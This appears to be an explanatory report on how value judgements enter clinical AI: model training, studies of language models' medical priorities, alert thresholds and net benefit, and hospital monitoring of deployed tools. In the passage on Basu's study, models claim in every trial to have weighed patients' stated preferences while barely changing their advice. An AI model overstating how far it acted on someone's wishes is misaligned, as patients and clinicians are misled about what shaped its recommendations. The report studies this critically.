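A language model also has tendencies before any hospital or insurer gives it instructions. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text that they have selected and filtered. In the next stage, fine-tuning, contractors write examples of good answers, and other people rank several answers to the same question. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with it.

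The reward model is the closest thing here to a prediction target. It is a proxy for good answers based on a particular group's preferences, and the group can be small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. Human raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had screened the contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, but that is different from asking patients how they would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

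Vendors and hospitals then add their own instructions, examples and software. Yu and colleagues find value judgments at every stage, and even in the simple equation doctors use to estimate kidney function. Added guidance doesn't always have the intended effect. Harvard Magazine reports that Kohane compared three language models' choices about which of two simulated patients to prioritize with his own, then gave the models some of his decisions as examples. Afterwards, GPT-4's choices matched his more often, while those of Anthropic's Claude matched his less often.

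### Inferring priorities from decisions

Asking a model about its values may not reveal how it will advise patients. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) instead infer a model's priorities from its choices on VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. One dilemma is whether to hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency.

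The test uses four values that are standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each value, a recommendation gets +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting one recommendation's score from the other's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2. Chandak and colleagues then find the weights, w, that best explain a model's or physician's choices across all the cases:

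log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = w(autonomy) × Δ(autonomy) + w(beneficence) × Δ(beneficence) + w(nonmaleficence) × Δ(nonmaleficence) + w(justice) × Δ(justice)

A further step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%. A decision-maker who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when this means sacrificing other values, gets a large share for autonomy.

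A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of 110 candidates and edited about half of those they kept. Twelve language models answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Individual models were far more consistent, with the typical model giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. This consistency had little to do with whether the physicians agreed. The models' written explanations usually discussed values on both sides.

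Eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range that Chandak and colleagues observed among individual physicians. For the other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro), autonomy accounted for between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Each case included the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative, so these models' advice apparently depended much less on those wishes than the physicians' choices did.

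The exact percentages are uncertain. When eight physicians rescored the recommendations without seeing the original scores, pairs of them agreed on average only 59% of the time. With the new scores, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The scheme also leaves out some choices that matter to hospitals, such as how many false alarms to accept in emergency triage to avoid one missed case.

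OpenAI partly funded the study, which still reported an unflattering result for the company's model. A more important limitation for patients is that the comparison group was a convenience sample of physicians, mostly from academic medical centres. A model could match those physicians closely and still give advice that reflects different priorities from those of the patients who receive it.

### Whether stated preferences change the advice

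*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how four models respond when a patient states a preference outright. Each model received two cases drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. One patient was receiving chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case came in 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with a sentence stating a preference, such as wanting the safest option or a longer life despite side effects, for a total of 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

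When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1's averaged 3.0, and those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. When patients stated a preference, every model reported taking it into account in every usable trial, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu expected eight of the preferences to move the rating in a particular direction. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved as expected for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's for six, and Gemini's for five.

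The shift is 13% to 27% of the scale's four-point range. Basu also gives 3% to 7%, which seems to come from dividing by four twice. Even the larger figures may understate how responsive some models were, because a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative.

The perfect acknowledgment rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because Basu had instructed the models to integrate patients' preferences and to fill in a true-or-false field about whether they had acknowledged them. A small shift in advice isn't always a mistake, since a patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever they say about cost. The study used only two cases, ran each version once and relied on the models' own ratings, so it can't show how often the models should have changed their advice.

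It does show that a model's claim to have considered a patient's wishes is weak evidence that the wishes made a difference. Chandak and colleagues found something similar with a different method, reversing the value-related content of their cases. Three models changed their recommendations only 23% of the time, although rewording the cases without changing their meaning had much less effect.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient's preferences, using only the heart case. The two most successful asked it to score each treatment option against several criteria or to report its default leanings first. With each, the model's ratings matched five of the eight preferences instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking the model to list the patient's values before answering made its ratings slightly less responsive.

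### Labels for a model's values

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), published in *NEJM AI*, proposes that clinical AI tools carry a "Values In the Model" label. Kohane led the work as part of a project on responsible AI in health care, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. In the paper's example, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI scan, while a tool tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physical therapy. Both recommendations are defensible, and the man cannot tell from either one that money influenced it.

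Developers would supply part of the label by disclosing whether they had designed the tool to favour a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital seeking more fee-for-service income. Standard tests would supply the rest, showing whether the tool leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it balances autonomy against preventing harm, and how much priority it gives to saving resources. Clinicians, patients, insurers and others would answer the same test cases, so the label could show that a tool's answers usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients. VALUEPRISM lacks this comparison with patients.

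Making such a label accurate would be difficult. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2's default rating was 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case, so a single overall rating could mislead. One case per specialty is weak evidence, however. A label for the underlying model could become wrong as soon as a hospital or insurer added its own instructions, so the label would have to describe the product as installed. Someone would also have to repeat the tests after each significant update. According to the proposal, no existing organization has all the expertise needed to run the scheme.

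Basu compares the labels to food labels, but a shopper who dislikes what they read can buy something else. A hospital patient doesn't choose the software and may not know it is in use. The hospital chooses it, and if the hospital earns more from scans, it may see a tool's bias towards scans as an advantage. Disclosure helps the patient only if someone else acts on it or the patient has an alternative. A doctor who knows that a tool favours intervention can discount its advice. A patient considering elective surgery can seek a second opinion, but someone who arrives unconscious in an emergency room can't.

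The care management algorithm is another reason not to expect too much from disclosure alone. People in the industry knew that it predicted cost, which was standard practice, so a label stating this would have given many buyers no new information. The harm became clear only when researchers compared patients' scores with how sick they were. A label that included such comparisons for each patient group would give hospitals and regulators something specific to act on, even when patients can't act on it themselves.

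## Setting the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms

After developers choose what a model predicts, someone has to set its alert threshold. This requires a value judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. In the Yale data, for example, the question is whether catching one more patient was worth nearly 17 extra false alarms.

Letting a statistician pick the threshold doesn't avoid that judgement. A common method is to choose the threshold with the fewest total errors, but Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that this treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Stanford chose 65 for its deterioration alert because that cutoff maximized precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) at 20%, according to Gallo and colleagues, but those statistics don't show that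 this is the right balance between false alarms and missed cases for Stanford's patients. At those rates, four in five alerts are false and the system misses four in five of the events it is meant to predict.

Expert bodies also disagree about treatment thresholds. In 2013 the main US heart associations lowered the level of risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a US government-backed task force later set a higher threshold.

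### The threshold rule

Suppose a model accurately estimates that a patient has a probability p of deteriorating. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), where "cost" includes any kind of harm. If nobody acts, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If someone acts, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is therefore better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

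which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The risk threshold for acting depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad should act when the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 1% if a missed case is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Some patients do badly even when doctors catch the problem, so C_FN should include only the harm that catching it would have prevented. Wynants and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer and 15% if they find it, so finding it lowers the chance by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour carries a 5% chance of severe complications. A missed cancer therefore counts 16 times as much as an unnecessary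 operation (80 ÷ 5), and the threshold is 5 ÷ 85, about 6%. At that threshold, the model caught 98% of cancers and correctly classified 61% of benign tumours as low risk. At 31%, the threshold with the fewest total errors, it caught 88% of cancers and correctly classified 85% of benign tumours.

The rule also requires calibrated predictions, meaning that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% deteriorate. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

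### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit combines the two kinds of result into one number:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and p the threshold probability. The last term, p/(1 − p), equals C_FP ÷ C_FN and converts false alarms into the same unit as cases caught. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to work out the profit when paying in euros and selling in dollars. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of prostate cancer. He considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding one cancer.

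A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compares it with acting on every patient and acting on none. In a hypothetical study by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have an aggressive prostate cancer. Using the model is better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers. The model does miss some, but the net benefit already accounts for them, using the trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies set by the threshold.

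Yu and colleagues describe decision curves as an alternative to asking people to rate health outcomes numerically, which is slow and sensitive to how the questions are worded. A decision curve shows the results of each possible weighting of missed cases against false alarms, but someone still has to decide which weightings are reasonable.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tests predictions of death among patients in neurological intensive care. The decision curve looked favourable, yet nearly 70% of the patients the model classified as high risk in the external test survived to leave hospital. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts another examination, but it could kill a patient if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. A decision curve accounts for that risk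 only if the person choosing the threshold has considered it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 200 of whom deteriorate, and can set its alert at a low or a high threshold. The low threshold catches 160 of the 200 and produces 1,800 false alarms. The high threshold catches 100 and produces 400 false alarms. The low threshold therefore catches 60 more patients but adds 1,400 false alarms, so it is better only for someone who accepts more than about 23 additional false alarms per extra case caught (1,400 ÷ 60).

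The relevant figure for choosing between the two thresholds is the number of extra false alarms for each extra patient caught. The high threshold catches 100 patients with four false alarms each. The low threshold catches 60 more, with about 23 extra false alarms for each. That is too many for someone willing to accept 15, even though the low threshold averages only about 11 across all 160 patients.

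The table shows the net benefit of four policies per 10,000 admissions, measured in cases caught after deducting false alarms.

| Policy | Cost ratio of 10 | Cost ratio of 30 | Cost ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High threshold | 60 | 87 | 99 |
| Low threshold | −20 | 100 | 154 |
| Alert for every patient | −780 | −127 | 167 |

At a cost ratio of 10, the low threshold is worse than having no alert, even though it catches more patients than any other option except alerting for everyone.

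A patient could reasonably prefer the low threshold. On admission, it gives them an extra 14% chance of a false alarm and an extra 0.6% chance that the alert catches a deterioration. If a false alarm means being woken for a blood pressure check and a missed case could mean death, accepting 50 or 100 false alarms to avoid one missed case is not excessive.

Suppose each alert takes a nurse 20 minutes. The low threshold adds 1,460 alerts, including the 60 correct ones, so it takes about 487 more hours of nursing, or about eight hours for each extra patient caught. A nurse who cares about missed cases as much as the patient does could still prefer the high threshold, thinking that those eight hours would prevent more harm if spent on other patients.

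The budget holder's choice of threshold depends on who gets the savings from early treatment. If each response costs the hospital $50, the extra alerts cost $73,000, or about $1,200 per extra patient caught. If early treatment saves the hospital more than that per patient in intensive care, the budget holder should prefer the low threshold, as the patient does. But if the payer keeps the savings, or the hospital has to hire another nurse to answer the alerts, the high threshold may be cheaper. The patient, the nurse and the budget holder can agree on the model's accuracy and still choose different thresholds, because they weigh different consequences.

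### Recovering a language model's cost ratio

A language model that tells people whether to go to an emergency room has to make the same trade-off, usually without instructions about how. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) calculated the relative weights that models' answers imply for missed emergencies and false alarms. They started from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies and in about 10% of cases that were not emergencies.

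Clinicians wrote the test's vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history. Each vignette had versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The main analysis covered 576 versions, including 64 emergencies. It excluded 384 in which physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency room. The trade-off matters most in these borderline cases, so a second analysis of 1,248 versions, which counted them as emergencies, is a useful check. Counting them that way is itself a cautious value judgement.

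Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning the consequences of a wrong decision. They asked for a yes-or-no decision in a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other. They then estimated the probability at which the model's decisions switched from no to yes, and used the threshold rule to infer how the model weighed the two kinds of error. For example, a model that switches at about 9% behaves as though a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

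The study tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning (how much the model works through a problem before it answers). The models were good at ranking patients by urgency, and the four compared most closely had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 in the main analysis. By default, all six gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary visits, some moderately and some strongly. The relative weight differed widely between models, and even between reasoning levels of the same model.

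The researchers then stated a cost ratio in the prompt, testing seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When they used reasoning, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted.

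GPT-5-mini reportedly powered ChatGPT Health during the earlier test. Prompting the model with a ratio of 5 or 10 increased the share of emergencies correctly sent to the emergency room by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the service's poor performance came from its unstated priorities. But a change in priorities alone should trade one kind of error for the other, so an improvement with no extra false alarms suggests that something else was wrong too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. They could not examine the service's hidden instructions or safeguards.

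The prompt also nearly stated the threshold rule, since it gave each error a numerical penalty and instructed the model to minimize the expected total. This may be why the models responded more strongly than those in Basu's study, where a patient only stated a preference. A vague instruction to "be careful" might have much less effect.

Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model could follow a ratio of ten exactly and still produce the wrong balance of errors. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choose a target cost ratio. The hospital can then find the threshold that gives its model the lowest weighted number of errors, and recheck it as patients or the model change.

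### Staffing as a hidden threshold

A hospital can also set the trade-off without discussing harm, by deciding how many people will answer alerts. If the 10,000 admissions in the invented example were spread over a year, the low threshold would produce between five and six alerts a day. A team that could answer only three a day would respond to 56% of them. If it chose which alerts to answer at random, it would reach about 89 of the patients who deteriorate, fewer than the 100 it could reach with the high threshold. If it answered the highest scores first, it would in effect be using a higher threshold than the official one.

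Ordinary net benefit doesn't account for limits on staff and beds. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) therefore calculates a "realized" net benefit, which counts only what the available staff or beds make possible. If an ICU has three free beds, for example, correctly identifying a fourth patient who needs one doesn't bring the usual benefit. A hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but each false alarm then does more harm. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, bases the threshold itself on how many alerts the service wants to receive.

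*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that ICU staff agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. Its example is a 20-bed unit where software scores every patient six times a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert and one alert in five is useful, staff get six alerts a day, about five of which need no action. If staff will tolerate only two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger one. Staff might also want at least one in three alerts to be useful.

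An alert budget limits the workload but doesn't determine how many cases are missed. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tests a model that predicts which ICU patients will die within 30 days. When it could flag only 10% of patients, the model identified 52% of the deaths in one set of records and 34% in another. Identifying 90% of the deaths would have meant flagging 37% of patients in the first set and 75% in the second. A manager who gave two hospitals the same alert budget could therefore be accepting far more missed cases at one than at the other.

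### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue can set in even when a team has time to answer every alert. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight algorithms that hospitals had put into use. Alert fatigue was among the most common barriers, mentioned in studies of three of them.

The number of false alarms that staff experience can be much higher than a validation study suggests. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing clinicians its scores. At a threshold of 25, the model produced six false alarms for every true one when the researchers counted each stay once, and 24 when they evaluated its predictions hour by hour. A hospital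 that had agreed to accept up to ten false alarms per true one would have approved the threshold on the first count and rejected it on the second.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the model's hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come closer to the start of sepsis. Duke's six-hour pause after each page could have the same drawback. But a page at Duke brings a nurse to assess the patient, which may make a second page less necessary, whereas nobody responded to the silent alerts in Boston.

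Kaiser Permanente, which runs both hospitals and an insurance plan, limits alert fatigue in another way. In Northern California, its deterioration alert goes first to trained nurses who work remotely and review the patient's chart. If they are concerned, they contact a response nurse at the hospital who has no regular patients. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme's introduction at 19 hospitals. Patients who reached the alert threshold where the programme was running were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (plausible range 10% to 22%) than similar patients where it hadn't started.

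This result is more encouraging than what Yin and colleagues found when they pooled randomized trials, but Kaiser mostly did not randomize the order in which hospitals joined, and the evaluators had helped to develop the programme. The benefit also can't be credited to the threshold alone, since the hospitals gained round-the-clock response nurses. The programme does show that a hospital can reduce the burden of false alarms by paying someone to screen alerts before they interrupt the ward.

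### Who sets thresholds in practice

Published accounts mostly describe clinicians and managers choosing thresholds with workload in mind. Kaiser's two pilot hospitals had a "workload and threshold" group, according to Dummett, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice*. Before the launch, staff agreed on a threshold of 8% risk within 12 hours. Clinicians would have to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who would deteriorate, which they found acceptable, although the system would catch only about 25% of cases. (Escobar and colleagues give 49% for the same threshold in the later programme, which scored patients every hour instead of every six.)

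By the threshold rule, 8% is right for someone who would accept 11.5 false alarms to avoid one missed case. The staff seem to have based this ratio on how much work they could manage, not on how much harm a missed case does. Kaiser also had a group on patients' preferences, but it dealt with end-of-life care.

A bad experience with false alarms can lead a hospital to set a higher alert threshold. One emergency department had tried a sepsis alert that produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes how the team chose the next system's threshold to avoid alert fatigue. That system caught 76% of cases, just short of the 80% target.

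Some hospitals keep adjusting thresholds after launch. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes how leaders of a virtual medicine service reviewed the thresholds for wearable monitors with frontline nurses. Technicians there dismissed about half of the alerts before they reached a nurse. The cancer teams in *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* repeatedly debated thresholds for patients' symptom reports. They stopped some alerts in the first days after surgery because pain is normal then.

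Vendors influence which threshold a hospital starts with. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation of its sepsis model but leaves the final choice to each health system. A hospital without the staff for a local study may keep the recommended number.

These accounts come from teams that were interested enough in their alerts to write about them, so they may not be typical. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that papers on only two of the eight sepsis algorithms discussed what determined the threshold. Patients and payers seem to have had little direct part in the decisions. Managers can influence the threshold without attending the meeting, because the clinicians who do attend have to choose one that produces no more alerts than the existing staff can handle.

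### Patients who differ

A single threshold applies the same weighting of missed cases against false alarms to everyone on the ward, including people who would disagree with it. Averaging their preferences doesn't solve this. If half the patients would accept 5 false alarms per extra case caught and half would accept 45, an average of 25 suits neither group. Using doctors' judgements instead is no better, since Wynants and colleagues note that these tend to differ from patients' views, which matter more.

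One option is to let the threshold vary by patient. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, with an older man whose doctor doubts the value of early detection. The two men could make different decisions about a biopsy even with the same estimated risk. Wynants and colleagues prefer this approach when there is time to talk, but emergencies leave little time for it.

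Working out how each patient weighs a missed case against a false alarm is also hard. In the "standard gamble," a method Yu and colleagues describe, a person chooses between certain life in poorer health and a gamble that could restore normal health or kill them. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. Few hospitals could conduct this interview with everyone they admit.

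Patients on a ward share nurses, so a low alert threshold for one patient may bring a nurse to that bedside more often and make others wait longer. Broad patient categories are more practical than individual thresholds. Kaiser, for example, doesn't calculate alert scores for patients who have chosen comfort care only. Thresholds can also vary for clinical reasons. In *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, ICU staff wanted different alarm limits depending on which of six causes was behind a patient's sudden decline.

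The other reply is to use a range of cost ratios. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the lowest and highest number of false positives that someone could sensibly tolerate to find one true case. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range. In the invented example, if everyone's cost ratio is between 30 and 100, the low threshold is better for all of them, so they don't have to agree on an exact number. If the ratios run from 10 to 50, neither threshold is best for everyone, and people with ratios below 23 have a real disagreement with those above it.

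Whoever sets the limits on the range of risk thresholds can still exclude someone. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. A man who fears the procedure more than the cancer might want a higher threshold, which the curve doesn't cover.

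## Choosing the metrics a hospital monitors

Once a system is running, someone has to decide which metrics to judge it by. That choice determines which problems the hospital will notice. If the hospital tracks only whether its sepsis alert is online, it won't learn that nurses have stopped reading the alerts.

### Building a monitoring plan

Stanford Health Care uses a framework that covers both predictive models and language models. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide monitoring into three parts:

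- System integrity means that the software runs without errors and that changes to the hospital's other computer systems haven't disrupted it.
- Performance means that its output stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore the data, changes.
- Impact means that it still benefits clinicians and patients.

For each metric, the plan states when staff will review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. Here is how a hospital might fill in such a plan for a deterioration alert (the entries are invented):

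| Part | Metric | Review | Who acts | Action if the metric worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of scheduled scores that arrive on time | Daily | IT lead | Repair the data feed and warn the wards |
| Performance | Sensitivity and PPV, overall and by patient group | Every three months | Data scientist | Recalibrate the model or move the threshold |
| Impact | Share of alerts that bring a nurse to the bedside | Monthly | Head of nursing | Change who receives alerts, or add staff |
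| Impact | Deaths and ICU transfers, against a comparison group | Yearly | Chief medical officer | Keep, change or retire the alert |

Each row also needs a rule for how much change is too much. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write the rule for performance as a statistical test. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance afterwards, staff should act when the data show that

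M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest drop they consider acceptable. The test can tell them whether a drop that large is likely to be real, but people still have to choose τ and decide what M measures. If M is the AUROC and τ is 0.05, a fall from 0.85 to 0.81 triggers nothing, even if the alert now misses many more patients at the threshold the hospital uses.

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) drew on discussions with health system leaders, developers and regulators, and found that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. They recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, with oversight from a separate team that preferably includes neither of them. Separate oversight seems wise, because someone who championed a tool has a reason to read an ambiguous result favourably.

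Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that complex organizations often have conflicting priorities and definitions of success, which makes monitoring harder to put into practice. A plan like the one above doesn't resolve those conflicts. Suppose nurses respond to more alerts, their workload rises and deaths stay the same. Everyone knows which row of the plan they are responsible for, but they can't tell from the plan whether to keep the alert.

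### Stanford's metrics in use

Stanford's ChatEHR system lets language models read a patient's entire medical record. Clinicians can ask it questions, and seven "automations" perform fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be eligible for hospice care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers et al., 2026) describes how staff monitor the system. For each new automation, staff assemble a test set of real records with answers from clinicians, then rerun the test whenever the language model changes. Where possible, staff also ask clinicians during their normal work whether they agree with the output.

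The standard for good performance depends on the task. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions that a patient might be suitable for a consultation, now or later. For a tool that looks for infections after surgery, the target is only 10%, because it is meant to catch nearly every infection and leave a trained reviewer to reject the false alarms. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that the infection tool is failing. Neither percentage measures how many patients the tools missed.

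Stanford measures the tool's impact by tracking how often staff refer patients to inpatient hospice care after clinicians confirm them as hospice candidates. The rate is 20%. This shows that the tool influences care, but more referrals aren't always better, and neither are more advance care planning conversations.

Stanford's finance team also built a tool that estimates each automation's value in cost savings, time savings and revenue growth. One automation finds patients who could move to a unit for less severe illness, which frees beds for sicker patients. It supports about 1,700 transfers a year, and Shah and colleagues estimate the added revenue at $2.4 million or more. The hospice tool saves an estimated 6,570 staff hours a year, or three full-time jobs, but Shah and colleagues found its financial impact hard to quantify, partly because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit. The transfer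 tool is the clear success by revenue, but a dying patient might value the hospice tool more.

Some of these estimates depend heavily on assumptions. ChatEHR's chat function is estimated to save $2.2 million a year, based on 100 daily users who each ask three questions, save 10 minutes per question and earn $120 an hour. The 10 minutes is an assumption, and if the true figure were two minutes, the saving would be about $440,000. Shah and colleagues also warn that the saved time often comes in fragments too short for other work.

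Shah and colleagues estimate total savings of $6 million in the first year, excluding any benefit from better care. In one case they describe, nearly 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify a patient's cancer, but ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution that led doctors to the answer. That may have mattered enormously to the patient, but they consider such benefits almost impossible to quantify. Stanford's ethics assessments of some tools do consider burdens and fairness, and can suggest further metrics.

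Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, distinguishes "hard" from "soft" value in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Hard value includes revenue, savings, length of stay and readmissions. Soft value includes a better working experience for doctors, which Sharp says a hospital can't dismiss. Length of stay and readmissions matter to patients as well as to the hospital's finances, since patients want to go home sooner and stay there, but a shorter stay counts as hard value whether or not the patient felt ready to leave.

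### What US hospitals report

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it. Chang and colleagues give these figures from the 2024 survey:

| Activity | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hospitals are evaluating more of their models. In 2023, 63% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The survey didn't cover monitoring after deployment.

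These results are self-reported, and only 51% of the hospitals surveyed in 2024 responded. A "yes" could mean a daily dashboard or one check a year, and interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that ad hoc methods are common. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, yet nearly one in five answered that they didn't know whether anyone monitored the models.

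Three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. They most often named a dedicated AI committee (66%) and department leaders (60%), while 41% named IT staff. Sharing responsibility can bring in different views of success, but each group may also assume that another is checking. The survey's list of possible evaluators did not include patients or payers.

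The share of these hospitals using predictive AI to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A hospital can judge such tools partly by payments and filled appointments, which it already records. It would need other data to learn whether patients received larger bills or waited longer for urgent care.

Outside these surveys, evidence of monitoring is thin. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals can still monitor tools that came without such a plan, so this is compatible with the 79% above. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four research databases for studies of how clinical AI is evaluated after development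 and found only 18. Few of these examined live monitoring, and radiology was overrepresented. Hospitals have apparently not published results from most of the monitoring they report.

### What counts as a correct prediction

Sepsis has no single definitive test, so anyone who evaluates a sepsis alert has to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Those decisions have led to very different conclusions about Epic's sepsis model.

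Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These results were worse than earlier reports had suggested. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, noted that Epic disputed the findings.

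Part of the discrepancy may have come from how Epic built the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions nonclinical outcome labels and the use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already. If the score then rises, the prediction can count as correct even though the doctor learns nothing new from it.

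In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues proposed a stricter test that counts only predictions made before clinicians start treating the patient. This is closer to what a hospital wants from an early warning. In outside evaluations of the first version, AUROCs have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to Tuttle and colleagues.

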